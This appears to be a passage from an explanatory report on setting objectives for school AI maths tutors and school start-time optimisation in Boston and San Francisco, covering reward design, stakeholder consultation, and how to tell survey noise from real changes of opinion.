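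Two problems a week might be a reasonable minimum for students using an AI maths tutor. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes one called Goblins, which a district in Arizona offered to 6,000 middle schoolers in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and about half the students solved at least two a week. Those students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less. The study can't show that Goblins caused the difference, because motivated students may have practised more.

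### Training a tutor on solutions and teaching quality

None of these trials compared tutors trained on different rewards. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, did so with simulated students. Their reward combines correct answers with a judgement of the teaching, and training works as follows:

1. The software selects one of 10,000 maths problems that the simulated student can solve sometimes but not reliably.
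2. Two small language models, one as tutor and one as student, discuss the problem for up to 16 turns. They do this eight times.
3. After each conversation, the student model answers the problem several times. The share of correct answers is r_sol.
4. A third model checks whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it was helpful, judging each question twice. If all four judgements are favourable, r_ped is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
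5. The software calculates each conversation's reward and compares it with the others in the group of eight. It then adjusts the tutor to make replies from the better conversations more likely.

The reward is

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

The formula subtracts λ (lambda) from the student's success rate whenever a judgement is unfavourable. Suppose a tutor can state the answer, after which the student is right every time, or give hints, after which the student is right 60% of the time. Only stating the answer is judged unfavourably. With λ = 0.25, stating the answer scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and giving hints scores 0.6, so training favours stating the answer. With λ = 0.75, stating the answer scores only 0.25, so training favours hints. The two scores are equal at λ = 0.4, the difference between the success rates.

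When λ is above 1, a conversation that fails the check scores below zero, so it always ranks below one that passes, however often the student gets the problem right. The penalty then works almost like a hard constraint, although training only makes conversations that fail less likely and doesn't rule them out.

The researchers tested the trained tutors on 500 other problems, using a judge from a different family of models. They also scored teaching quality with an automatic measure that they had not used in training.

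| Tutor | Gain in student's success rate, in percentage points | Conversations that gave away the solution | Teaching quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

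With no penalty, the tutor learned to give the solution away in nine conversations out of ten. Higher penalties generally reduced this but also lowered students' success somewhat. The trend was not steady, and the tutor with λ = 1 was worse on all three measures than the one with λ = 0.75. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training can be unstable, so raising the penalty slightly might not make the tutor slightly stricter. A school should test several trained tutors and choose one by its results.

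The gain in the success rate also doesn't measure learning, because the student model answers with the conversation still available and can repeat a solution it has just seen. The researchers say a delayed test on related problems would measure learning better. They have not tried the tutor with real students, and no teacher judged the conversations. A school could ask its own teachers to write the judge's criteria and check a sample of its verdicts, so that the reward reflects their idea of good teaching.

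### Whether to override what students ask for

A tutor that withholds an answer refuses a student's request. The case for refusing is that the request often conflicts with one of her own goals. She wants the answer so she can finish the exercise, but she is doing the exercise to pass the exam, and the Turkish students show how finishing it that way can make passing harder. Chung told The Hechinger Report that "Students usually don't know what they don't know." Schools also often overrule pupils, for example by making them take algebra.

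The objection is that this is paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good. A nurse who studies part-time and has an assignment due at midnight may sensibly want the answer now and plan to learn the method on Sunday, but a test score doesn't reflect her work schedule. The experimental results are also averages, so they don't show that every student misjudges their own learning. A supplier that assumes students don't know what is good for them can also dismiss any complaint as further proof that they don't.

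The case for refusing is stronger for a 12-year-old in a maths lesson than for the nurse. It applies only to requests that, when granted, have been shown in tests to harm learning. The Harvard and Turkish results don't justify ignoring a student who dislikes the tutor's tone or doesn't want it to store her conversations. Refusing is also less effective at home, where a student can usually get the answer from another chatbot.

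Persuading students may make some refusals unnecessary. In a later physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining the evidence for active learning, including the gap between how much students feel they have learned and how they score on tests. At the end of the semester, 75% of students said the talk had helped them feel more favourable towards active classes. The course had no comparison group, and students may have told the instructor what he wanted to hear. Deslauriers and colleagues also recommend an early test so that students can see how much they have learned.

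Another compromise is to let students choose the goal and teachers the method. One student might choose to prepare for next week's test, and another to learn a topic she needs for a physics course. In the reward above, a student's goal would determine which problems count towards r_sol, while teachers would write the judge's criteria and choose λ. Some goals, such as "finish this by midnight", also determine the method, so the school would still have to decide which goals to offer. Students' goals may also change as they learn, so they need to be able to choose again.

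A school can also let students who have attempted a problem see the solution, even when the tutor would withhold it. A few days later, the tutor sets them a similar problem and gives no help. If students who often ask for solutions do as well on these later problems as other students, the school has little reason to keep withholding solutions.

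## Revising an objective with the people affected, in Boston and San Francisco

A school can change an AI tutor's reward after a few weeks of results. School start times are harder to revise, because families arrange work, childcare and sleep around them. In 2017, Boston's school district used an optimiser to choose new start times for the whole city, with goals drawn from a long public consultation. It withdrew the plan within weeks. San Francisco changed its start times in 2021 and kept them. The researchers Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin worked on both projects.

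### What satisfaction cost in buses

Boston had set most of its school start times in 1990. It sorted schools into three groups, which started at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The groups were supposed to swap times every five years, but the district never enforced this. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although American paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later than those in poorer ones.

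Staggered start times save money because one bus can serve up to three schools in a morning. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes a routing algorithm that let Boston remove 50 buses in 2017 without changing any start times, saving almost $5 million. The district then asked the researchers to help with the start times as well.

It had already surveyed parents and staff in autumn 2016. Respondents scored 11 start times, every 15 minutes from 7:00 to 9:30, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). The survey got more than 10,000 responses, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back*. The researchers turned the answers into a satisfaction score for any timetable:

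1. They rescaled each person's answers so that the favourite time counted as 1 and the least favourite as 0.
2. For each school, they averaged the scores for its proposed start time, with a parent counting twice as much as a member of staff.
3. They averaged the schools' scores, giving more weight to schools with more students.

Like any rescaling from 0 to 1, the first step hides how much people care.

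The researchers then calculated a trade-off curve between this score and the number of buses. The cheapest timetable needed 450 buses, compared with 530 for the existing start times with the best routes. At the high-satisfaction end of the curve, each extra point could require dozens more buses and, according to Bertsimas and colleagues, cost tens of millions of dollars. That dollar figure looks too high for a single year. Boston saved about $100,000 per bus, so 50 more buses would cost about $5 million.

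Satisfying people's preferences was expensive partly because people at the same school wanted different start times. At one elementary school that started at 7:30, only 17% of parents chose that time as their favourite, but the parents did not agree on an alternative. Across the city, families and staff tended to favour 8:00 to 8:30. If every school started then, few buses could serve more than one school.

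The district concluded that maximising the average score made little sense, because any start time would have supporters and critics at every school. It turned to broader goals, which made the problem easier to solve but gave less weight to the survey's evidence about which times most people disliked.

### Four goals in one objective

The district's consultation suggested four main goals, which it wanted to achieve fairly across the city:

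- more high school students starting after 8:00
- fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00
- priority for schools with many pupils who have special educational needs
- lower transport costs, with the savings spent in classrooms.

Bertsimas and colleagues expressed each goal as a set of costs and looked for the timetable with the lowest total:

total = sum over all goals of weight × (costs for single schools + costs for pairs of schools)

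A single-school cost depends only on that school's start time. For the first goal, a high school with 1,000 students might have a cost of 1,000 if it started at 7:30 and 0 if it started at 8:30.

The researchers set transport costs for pairs of schools, because whether a bus can serve one school after another depends on both start times. They gave each pair of bus trips a cost of −1 if a bus could begin the second trip as soon as it finished the first. The cost rose steadily to 0 as the time between the trips approached a cutoff. With a cutoff of 30 minutes, for example, a gap of six minutes would cost −0.8. The cost was also 0 if no bus could make both trips. The researchers added up these costs for all the trips of two schools to get the cost for the pair. They also included a term to keep the start times spread out, because otherwise the solver tended to choose too few early and late ones.

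Terms for pairs of schools can also represent fairness. If a and b are the costs of the start times at two schools, the squared gap between them is a² − 2ab + b². The first and last terms each depend on one school, and the middle term depends on both. The same method works for the gap between two neighbourhoods' average costs.

Policymakers chose the weights in the objective. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs and found that the district could help both teenagers and young children at little or no extra cost. But the objective covered only the factors somebody had thought to include, and families also arranged their mornings around other things.

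### The new timetable and its withdrawal

The proposed timetable did well on the goals the district had chosen.

| | Existing times | Proposed times |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White students starting between 8:00 and 9:00 | 39% | About 54% |

The last row comes from *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review. The other major racial groups would also have reached about 54%, from lower starting points. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that the district could put as much as $18 million into classrooms.

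To do this, the district had to change the start times of 105 of its 125 schools. WBUR reported that 17 schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier, and five at least two hours later.

On 6 December 2017, Boston's School Committee unanimously approved a policy that future school start times should optimise the agreed goals. Families saw their schools' new times the next evening. By Sunday morning, more than 4,500 people had signed a petition against them, and the number later passed 8,000. On 22 December, the superintendent withdrew the plan. His letter said the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (Mission Hill Gazette: *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community*). According to K-12 Dive, the district never introduced those times.

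Some of the people affected objected especially strongly. The Henderson School, which teaches pupils with special needs alongside others from kindergarten to grade 12, would have started at 7:15 instead of 8:30. One of its pupils was a three-year-old who travelled with a walker and a nurse and needed almost two hours to get ready. The district had promised exceptions for schools like this. Its objective gave them extra weight, but a weighted sum can still assign one of them an early start if the gains elsewhere are large enough. A limit on how early these schools could start would have prevented this.

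### Why Boston's plan failed

The superintendent explained that the plan changed too much for families. None of the four goals was to limit change, although the model could have included such a goal. Bertsimas and colleagues describe adding a penalty whenever a school's start time differs from its current one. The day at the Mendell Elementary School would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. A parent there who worked long hours said his five-year-old might spend 11 hours a day at school. GBH reported that parents also objected to paying for more after-school care.

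Adding the average change to the objective might not have protected these families, because moving one school by 135 minutes adds as much to the average as moving nine schools of the same size by 15 minutes each. A cap on the change at any school would have prevented the largest moves. But the existing times favoured richer neighbourhoods, so, as Goodman points out, a plan with less change would have been less equitable.

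Another possible explanation is that the district heard too little from poorer families. Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates, and the survey could not show whether families with different incomes wanted different times for young children. To handle small samples, the researchers also added three imaginary parents with average views to every school, which made real parents' answers count for less where few responded. If the city's average score for 7:30 was 0.4 and three real parents at a school gave it an average of 0.1, the school's figure would rise to 0.25. With 97 real parents, it would rise only to about 0.11.

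Low response can't explain most of the protest, however. The final plan didn't maximise the survey score, and the researchers noticed that most critics at a School Committee meeting came from wealthier areas. The NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice opposed the plan for a different reason, that poorer households had less flexibility to adapt to new hours. Low response may explain why the district failed to anticipate this objection, but a survey about preferred start times might not have revealed it even if everyone had answered.

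Families also saw the consequences late. The district spent 18 months consulting them, but Goodman writes that it did not effectively show how the changes would affect students' schedules or let families try the model. The Mendell parent said that others at the school remembered only general questions, such as whether they would favour an earlier start. A parent whose school started at 9:30 could easily say yes and mean 9:00. The survey that Bertsimas and colleagues describe did ask about specific times, so these parents may have been remembering a different consultation. Even a parent who had rated a 7:15 start in that survey had not seen a timetable that gave her school that time.

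This seems the most useful explanation, because showing families a draft would have revealed how much they minded the changes. Many parents said they supported later high school starts but objected to what the plan did to their own school. The district had treated agreement on goals as agreement on the weights. An earlier draft might only have led to earlier protests, but protests in the spring would at least have left time to try other weights before the School Committee voted. Goodman accepts that too many families might have rejected the changes however the district explained them.

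### San Francisco's spreadsheet

San Francisco's school district contacted Delarue in December 2020. California's new law required later starts for older students by autumn 2022, and the city's schools had as many as 18 start times. This time the researchers set out to give officials many acceptable timetables instead of recommending one.

The researchers began by simplifying the estimate of bus costs. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue works, the new model could produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. A rough estimate was good enough because they needed it to rule out timetables that cost too much, not to find the cheapest one. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand and built a Google spreadsheet where officials could tick conditions and see the best remaining options. The tool also showed effects on community preferences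 and existing routines, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

In a simplified, invented example, officials start with 3,000 affordable timetables. They tick a box that requires nearby elementary schools to finish together, so that teachers can train together, and 200 timetables remain. They then forbid any school from moving by more than 45 minutes, and none remain. When they raise that limit to 60 minutes, 12 remain. Within a few minutes, they have learned that the 45-minute limit conflicts with the shared finish time and that a 60-minute limit does not. If they had to send each change to the researchers and wait for a reply, they would probably try far fewer changes.

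Delarue and his colleagues also made a simple mathematical model of how officials and researchers work together. When each team needs the other's results to continue, both spend time waiting. The model suggests that making the teams less dependent on each other helps more than making either one faster. A district might therefore gain more from a tool that officials can use alone than from a better solver.

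By April 2021, San Francisco had assigned its schools to one of three start times, 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The plan aligned finishing times at many nearby elementary schools. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the study by Delarue, Zhen Lian and Martin, reports that the district changed the schedules of all 133 schools that year and saved more than $5 million a year on transport. SFUSD's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26* still lists the three times for early-education programmes, apart from some that start at 7:30.

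Officials, not families, revised the plan. They knew the district well and could represent some of the families' concerns, but a parent with children at two schools could not tick a box to keep the schools' start times close together. San Francisco is therefore better evidence for letting officials explore trade-offs than for letting everyone affected do so.

### How many people answered the 2022 survey

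In spring 2022, the district surveyed families and staff about the new times. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, while INFORMS puts the figure at nearly 28,000. But Patel's *Surprise?*, a student research poster from Georgia Tech, counts 6,304 responses, of which 531 left the satisfaction question blank.

The larger figures are most likely the number of people invited. The district, SFUSD, said it was inviting all elementary and K–8 families, and Patel reports response rates from under 10% at some schools to almost 50% at others. If the district invited between 27,000 and 28,000 people, about 23% responded, and about 21% answered the question on satisfaction. No source explicitly gives the number of invitations, so these percentages are estimates.

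On a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), the average was 3.26, slightly above neutral. The averages differed between groups.

| Group | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 2.90 |
| African American | 2.98 |
| Declined to state | 3.11 |
| Filipino | 3.14 |
| White | 3.24 |
| Two or more races | 3.25 |
| Asian | 3.41 |
| Pacific Islander | 3.68 |

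Patel adjusted the overall average to match the district's make-up by race, school and other characteristics, one at a time. No adjustment changed it by more than 0.04. This suggests the mix of groups in the sample did not distort the average much, but these adjustments can't show whether people who answered felt differently from people in the same group who didn't answer. Satisfaction tended to be slightly lower at schools with higher response rates, so unhappy families may have been more likely to reply.

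Getting a preferred time made a much bigger difference. Parents' satisfaction averaged 4.09 if they got their first choice, 2.73 if they got their second, and 1.84 if they got their third. If everyone who rated their satisfaction falls into one of these groups, between 39% and 63% got their first choice. With only three start times, average satisfaction can therefore be above neutral even when many families are clearly unhappy.

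Patel also estimated that satisfaction fell by 0.031 points for each minute later a school started, or almost a full point for half an hour. This estimate is rough because everyone at a school experienced the same change, which makes its effect hard to separate from other differences between schools.

INFORMS reports that a majority approved of the new times. It also says the redesign improved teenagers' sleep, but the survey covered elementary and K–8 schools, so it can't show that. High school students had the most to gain from the later start, and most of their parents weren't surveyed.

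### The deadline, the pandemic and smaller changes

Besides the spreadsheet, San Francisco differed from Boston in facing a legal deadline, set by California, that prevented it from keeping all its old times. Boston could always keep its old times, and did so after two weeks of protest. Officials in San Francisco could also tell unhappy parents that the state required later starts for older students. The law did not set start times for elementary schools, but those schools depended on the same buses.

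The pandemic may have helped too. San Francisco's schools were online in 2020–21, so many families had to organise new routines for the reopening anyway. Delarue called it "an opportunity to start with a clean slate." But the lower satisfaction where schools started later suggests that parents still compared the new times with the old ones.

San Francisco's changes may simply have been easier to accept. The earliest new start time there was 7:50, so a school that had started at 9:30 could move at most 100 minutes earlier, compared with 135 minutes at the Mendell in Boston. If the researchers or the officials chose the three start times to avoid larger moves, the researchers deserve some credit, but a district could set such a limit without a spreadsheet.

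San Francisco probably made a change because of the deadline, and the optimiser helps explain why the change saved money. It is much less clear how far the spreadsheet led families to accept it. Drossman and colleagues, one of whom is Martin, say the Boston plan failed because people felt excluded. That fits Goodman's account, but the two cities differed in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered. Other Californian districts faced the same deadline and also reopened after the pandemic, so comparing those that let officials explore timetables with those that didn't would give better evidence.

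### Drawing school zones when conditions conflict

San Francisco has also used optimisation to redesign its school zones, as part of replacing the choice system that had failed to integrate its schools. Under the new policy, each zone contains several schools, and families rank those in their zone. The boundaries therefore determine which schools a family can choose from and how much pupils from different neighbourhoods can mix.

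Conditions on zones can easily be incompatible. In an invented example, four neighbourhoods of equal size lie in a row, and 80%, 60%, 20% and 10% of their pupils come from low-income families. The district wants two zones of two neighbourhoods each. Each zone must be in one piece, and its share of low-income pupils must be within 15 percentage points of the 42.5% average. The only way to keep both zones in one piece is to pair the first two neighbourhoods and the last two. Their shares are then 70% and 15%, both 27.5 points from the average, so neither zone meets the second condition.

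A solver can show that no plan meets both conditions, but not which one to relax. If the district allows zones in separate pieces, it can join the first neighbourhood with the last and the middle two with each other. The shares become 45% and 40%, but some children have to travel across the city. If it insists on zones in one piece, it has to accept much less mixing. A parent who supported both conditions in a survey has not said which she would give up, so the district has to show her the possible maps and ask.

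Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo, in *Optimization Meets Participation*, report that their work informed the zone policy, which the district approved in 2020 for use from 2026–27. WiDS Worldwide's *Student Assignment Design and Public Sector Research Collaborations* (August 2023) still gave 2026 as the start. Both describe a plan, and neither confirms that the zones took effect. Until a source does, the zones are an example of design with public input but not evidence of how such a design works for families.

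### Conversations with simulated stakeholders

Parents might find it easier to talk to an assistant than to use a spreadsheet with thousands of timetables. Drossman and colleagues tested this idea on their simplified version of San Francisco's start-time problem, with language models playing the stakeholders. They created 109 sets of preferences and gave each set to four simulated stakeholders, two who spoke vaguely and two who spoke precisely. All four learned whether a timetable was the best possible one for them, and one of each pair also learned which of their wishes it met. Each of the 436 stakeholders talked to eight assistants, for a total of 3,488 conversations.

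The 65% success rate, compared with 17% after one exchange, comes from the 436 conversations with one assistant, which had detailed instructions and the four fixed tools. Those conversations averaged 6.5 turns.

One simulated parent shows why a single message often fails. The parent wants the Ortega preschool to start as early as possible, and scores timetables as follows:

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
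| Ortega starts at 7:50 | 0.252 |
| Ortega starts at 8:40 | 0.126 |
| Ortega starts at 9:30 | 0 |
| Start times change by less than 11.5 minutes on average | 0.416 |
| Fewer than 2,500 students start at the same time | 0.332 |

No timetable achieves everything, and the highest possible score is 0.748, the sum of the last two rows. The best timetable for this parent therefore keeps Ortega's start at 9:30. An assistant that granted the request for a 7:50 start could reach at most 0.252 + 0.416 = 0.668. To do better, it has to find out what the parent would accept in exchange for a late start.

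The success rate depended on how the stakeholders spoke and what they were told about each timetable. The table compares the assistant that had tools with a general-purpose chatbot that had neither tools nor instructions about the problem.

| Simulated stakeholder | Assistant with tools | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, told only whether a timetable is the best | 44.0% | 24.8% |
| Vague, with detailed feedback | 69.7% | 37.6% |
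| Precise, told only whether a timetable is the best | 70.6% | 32.1% |
| Precise, with detailed feedback | 76.1% | 31.1% |

Most of the experiments used GPT-4.1. With the newer GPT-5, the chatbot's overall success rate rose from 31.4% to 44.7%, while the rate for the assistant with tools stayed about the same, at 63.3%. Models released since then may have narrowed the gap further. A bigger problem would be harder for the chatbot because, instead of using a solver, it often tried timetables one by one, which can work for ten schools but not for 133.

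Real parents are probably more like the vague simulated stakeholders than the precise ones. But even the vague ones had a tool that showed when they had found the best possible timetable, while real parents never know whether a better one exists. The 65% may therefore be too high for real parents, though they could also explain themselves better than a model instructed to be vague.

Each simulated stakeholder had a full table of points from the start, like the one for Ortega, and the points never changed. The conversation helped the assistant learn these preferences and helped the stakeholder learn which timetables were possible, but it could not show how a real person forms a preference or changes her mind. Drossman and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they interpret the gain from conversation as genuine preference discovery.

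The simulated stakeholders also cared only about one school's start time, the average change and the number of students starting together, all of which the assistant's tools could adjust. No simulated stakeholder could have raised the concerns that came up in Boston, such as a nurse's schedule, a father's night shifts or children at different schools.

Each stakeholder looked for the best timetable for one person. None had to accept a timetable chosen for somebody else, sign a petition or vote on the result. The method therefore can't show whether a district's families would accept a shared timetable, which was the problem in Boston. It is still a cheap way to compare assistants before real people use them, since all the conversations together cost about $800.

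## Telling a change of preference from noise

The simulated parents in the San Francisco tests had fixed preferences. A real parent may accept a timetable or a tutor one year and reject it the next. If its approval figures fall, a district has to work out whether people have changed their minds before it changes the objective.

### Five reasons why answers differ

Suppose a district asks parents every October whether they would accept an AI maths tutor for their child. One year 60% say yes, and the next year 50% do.

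| Reason | What might have happened | Data that would help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Some parents misread the question, or found it a close call and could have answered either way | The same question twice within a few minutes or days |
| New information | Parents read that some tutors give away answers | Questions about what parents know, asked each year |
| New circumstances | The school hired a human maths tutor | A record of each family's situation, and a comparison with families whose situation stayed the same |
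| A change in values | Parents now care more about independent work than about marks | Choices between fully described options, with reasons |
| A change in who is answering | More parents of older pupils replied | A panel, which follows the same people over time |

All five comparisons need fixed wording. If the first survey asks about "an AI tutor" and the second about "a chatbot", the district can't tell whether different answers reflect a change of opinion or the new wording. Even when the wording stays the same, what people picture can change. A parent who thought of ChatGPT one year may think of the AI summary above a Google search the next.

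New information and a change in values are the hardest to tell apart, because parents who learn something may also start to care about different things. The district can put the facts into the question, for example by describing a tutor that raises test scores by five points and never shows a full solution. If a parent's answer to that question later changes, news about what tutors do is less likely to be the reason. The district can also show a random half of parents the results of a trial before they answer. The difference between the two halves' average answers estimates how much that information changes their answers.

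### How far chance can move a percentage

The standard error of a difference is the typical size of the gap that chance creates between two random samples. For two percentages p₁ and p₂, written as fractions, from separate samples of n people each, it is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 400 parents in each sample, a fall from 60% to 50% has a standard error of √(0.24/400 + 0.25/400) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points, so the fall is about 2.9 standard errors. If opinion had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, less than one time in 200.

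With 100 parents in each sample, the standard error is 7 points, and the same fall is only about 1.4 standard errors. If opinion hadn't changed, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 24 points to a rise of about 4, so the district has too few answers to tell whether opinion changed or stayed the same.

The calculation covers only random sampling error. Suppose 70% of primary-school parents and 40% of secondary-school parents would accept the tutor. If two-thirds of the first sample are primary-school parents, 60% say yes. If only one-third of the second sample are, 50% say yes, although nobody has changed their mind. Larger samples would make this false change look more certain. The district should compare primary-school parents in the first sample with those in the second, or weight both samples to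 the same mix of primary- and secondary-school parents.

### Following the same people

A panel removes most of this problem and can also detect smaller changes. Suppose the district asks the same 100 parents both times, and 15 switch from yes to no while five switch from no to yes. Approval again falls by 10 points. If switches in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The advantage shrinks as more people switch. If 30 had switched from yes to no and 20 from no to yes, the same 10-point fall could easily be due to chance.

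To find out how many switches are errors, the district can repeat the question within a session. Say 12% of parents contradict themselves within a few minutes, and 20% give a different answer a year later. If everyone is equally prone to error, a parent who hasn't changed her mind will give different answers 12% of the time, and one who has will do so 88% of the time. The share who really changed, t, then satisfies

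0.12 × (1 − t) + 0.88 × t = 0.20

so t is about 0.105, or roughly one parent in ten. The estimate will be too high if parents remember their first answer and repeat it, because the district will then underestimate the error.

Panels also have weaknesses. People drop out, and those who stay may think more about AI because they are asked about it repeatedly.

### Repeated choices about kidneys

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how steady moral choices are by asking people the same questions up to ten times. The study was about kidney allocation, not schools. Online participants chose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney, based on features such as expected years of life gained and time on the waiting list. They made 60 choices per session over two weeks. Six of the choices recurred in every session, with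 the patients and features in a different order.

In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when almost everybody agreed on which patient to choose. On three disputed choices, they gave a different answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 answered all six choices the same way every time. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues report that participants changed their answers to disputed choices around 10% to 18% of the time on average.

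A switch may mean that someone was nearly indifferent between the two patients. Participants wavered most when the weights fitted to their other choices gave the patients similar scores. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of switching, because on each disputed choice participants took longer over the unusual answers, in one case 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1.

Close calls reveal the most about a person's weights, but they are also where answers are most likely to change from one day to the next. A designer learns little from hearing that a parent would accept a bus ride two minutes longer for a later school start but would refuse one 60 minutes longer. The designer needs to know whether the parent would accept 11 extra minutes or 13. It would be sensible to ask such questions more than once and record a range.

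*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, tried to separate unsteady answers from changing weights. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, again making choices about kidney allocation. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated choices 6% to 20% of the time. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session and compared each person's models across sessions. Some people gave unsteady answers while their fitted weights barely moved, which looks like noise around a fixed preference. In a group of 153, both the answers and the weights were relatively unstable.

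Other participants relied more and more on the one or two features they considered most important. They may have been working out what they believed, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have been tired, which would make the earlier ones better. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and also need people's reasons.

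I would not apply these percentages to parents. The participants had no stake in the decision, and two weeks is a short time for anyone's values to change. A parent choosing for her own child may have thought about the question for months, or may be facing it for the first time.

### What applicants learn after they apply

In education, the best evidence that preferences really change comes from cases where people learn something new. Some families in New York's high school match apply again after they learn which school their child got. *Match or Mismatch* (Narita, 2015) uses data from this system to show that families' choices change after the first match as they learn about schools.

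Factors other than learning can also affect families' later choices. Families may grow attached to a school because it offered their child a place, which economists call an endowment effect. They may also keep a place they no longer want because changing takes effort. Narita uses the lotteries for places to help separate these effects. For example, if two families submit the same list and only one wins a lottery for Oak, a later difference in how they rank Oak is probably due to the offer and what followed from it.

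The estimates suggest that underlying preferences change even more than the new choices show. Noise makes preferences look less stable than they are, but the effort of switching keeps some families from acting on a real change. If few families in a district apply again, that doesn't mean nearly all of them still want the school they first listed.

The order in which German university applicants receive offers can affect what they learn about their preferences. Germany's admissions system runs the early stages of deferred acceptance in real time, so a student can receive several offers on different days. If students already knew their rankings, the order of the offers should not matter. Grenet, He and Kübler (2022), in *Preference Discovery in University Admissions*, found that students accepted early offers more often than later ones, although the early offers were no more desirable and did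 not expire sooner.

Their explanation is that finding out about a university takes time, and students spend that time on places they know they can get. Suppose a student is considering five universities that look equally good, and has time to visit only the first one that makes an offer. If the visit is as likely to please as to disappoint her, she accepts that university half the time. If all five offers had arrived together, each university would have had a one-in-five chance of being accepted.

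Survey evidence also fits this account, but a student might favour an early offer out of attachment, as in New York. Rosmer's *A Comment on "Preference Discovery in University Admissions"* (2024) reproduced the main results from the study's data, which makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't show which explanation is right.

Grenet and colleagues propose sending early offers in a batch, so that students know which universities are available to them before they investigate any. When a district surveys parents about schools or tutors, it could help to tell them first which options are realistic. Parents could then spend their time on those options, and the district would collect fewer answers that are about to change.

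### How American students' views of AI have moved

The two conflicting surveys of American parents from summer 2026 can't show a trend, because they used different questions and samples. RAND has asked students the same questions more than once through its American Youth Panel, most recently in Schwartz and Diliberti (2026), *More Students Use AI for Homework*. The December 2025 survey had 1,214 respondents, according to MeriTalk.

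| | Earlier in 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI use for schoolwork harms critical thinking** | **February** | |
| All students | 54% | 67% |
| Middle school | 48% | 68% |
| High school | 55% | 65% |
| **Uses AI for homework** | **May** | |
| All students | 48% | 62% |
| Middle school | 30% | 46% |
| High school | 49% | 60% or 63% |

The overall figures on critical thinking come from *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026), and those on use come from eSchool News (2026). The figures by type of school come from Prothero's *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (2026). Prothero puts high school students' use in December at 60%, and K-12 Dive puts it at 63%.

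These students' use of AI and their worry about it both rose sharply, so a designer who treated use as approval would have misread them. They may use AI because their classmates do or because a deadline is close. Believing that AI harms critical thinking is also not quite the same as disapproving of it, since a student can believe this and still want her school to allow AI for some tasks.

The overall rise in worry is too large to be sampling error. If RAND had surveyed about 1,200 students at both dates, the 13-point rise would be more than six standard errors, though weighting the sample would reduce that somewhat. The evidence that middle schoolers changed more than high schoolers is weaker. With 300 students in each group at each date, the difference between a 20-point rise and a 10-point rise would be only about 1.8 standard errors.

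A change in who answered probably can't explain the rise among middle schoolers. Between February and December, the eighth-graders moved to high school and new sixth-graders arrived, so about a third of the group was new. If the other two-thirds still averaged 48%, the total would be below 68% even if every newcomer agreed. Turnover could explain the whole rise only if the departing eighth-graders had been much less worried than the pupils who stayed.

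The spread of AI use doesn't explain the rise in worry either. In December, 60% of students who used AI said it harmed critical thinking, compared with 78% of those who didn't use it, according to CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*. If those two percentages had been the same all year, growth in AI use would have slightly reduced overall worry.

New information is a plausible cause. Heather Schwartz, who co-directs the panel, told Prothero that a handful of studies now show AI working "like a crutch for students." Students may also have noticed effects on their own work. The percentages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations or to determine how many individuals changed their minds in each direction.

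Teachers' use of AI has grown too. In RAND's surveys, 25% of English, maths and science teachers used it for planning or teaching in 2023–24, according to CSBA's *Survey highlights how teachers and principals are using AI*. By spring 2025 the figure was 53%, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). New circumstances, such as more training, may explain part of the growth. RAND's *Supporting Responsible AI Use in Schools* says 48% of districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, substantially more than a year earlier.

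Comparing figures from different survey series would be misleading. The College Board found that 84% of high school students used generative AI for schoolwork at the end of a school year, up five points in a few months. RAND's December figure for homework is more than 20 points lower. Plotting the two together would show a large drop in use, although both series show a rise.

### The limits in New York and Los Angeles

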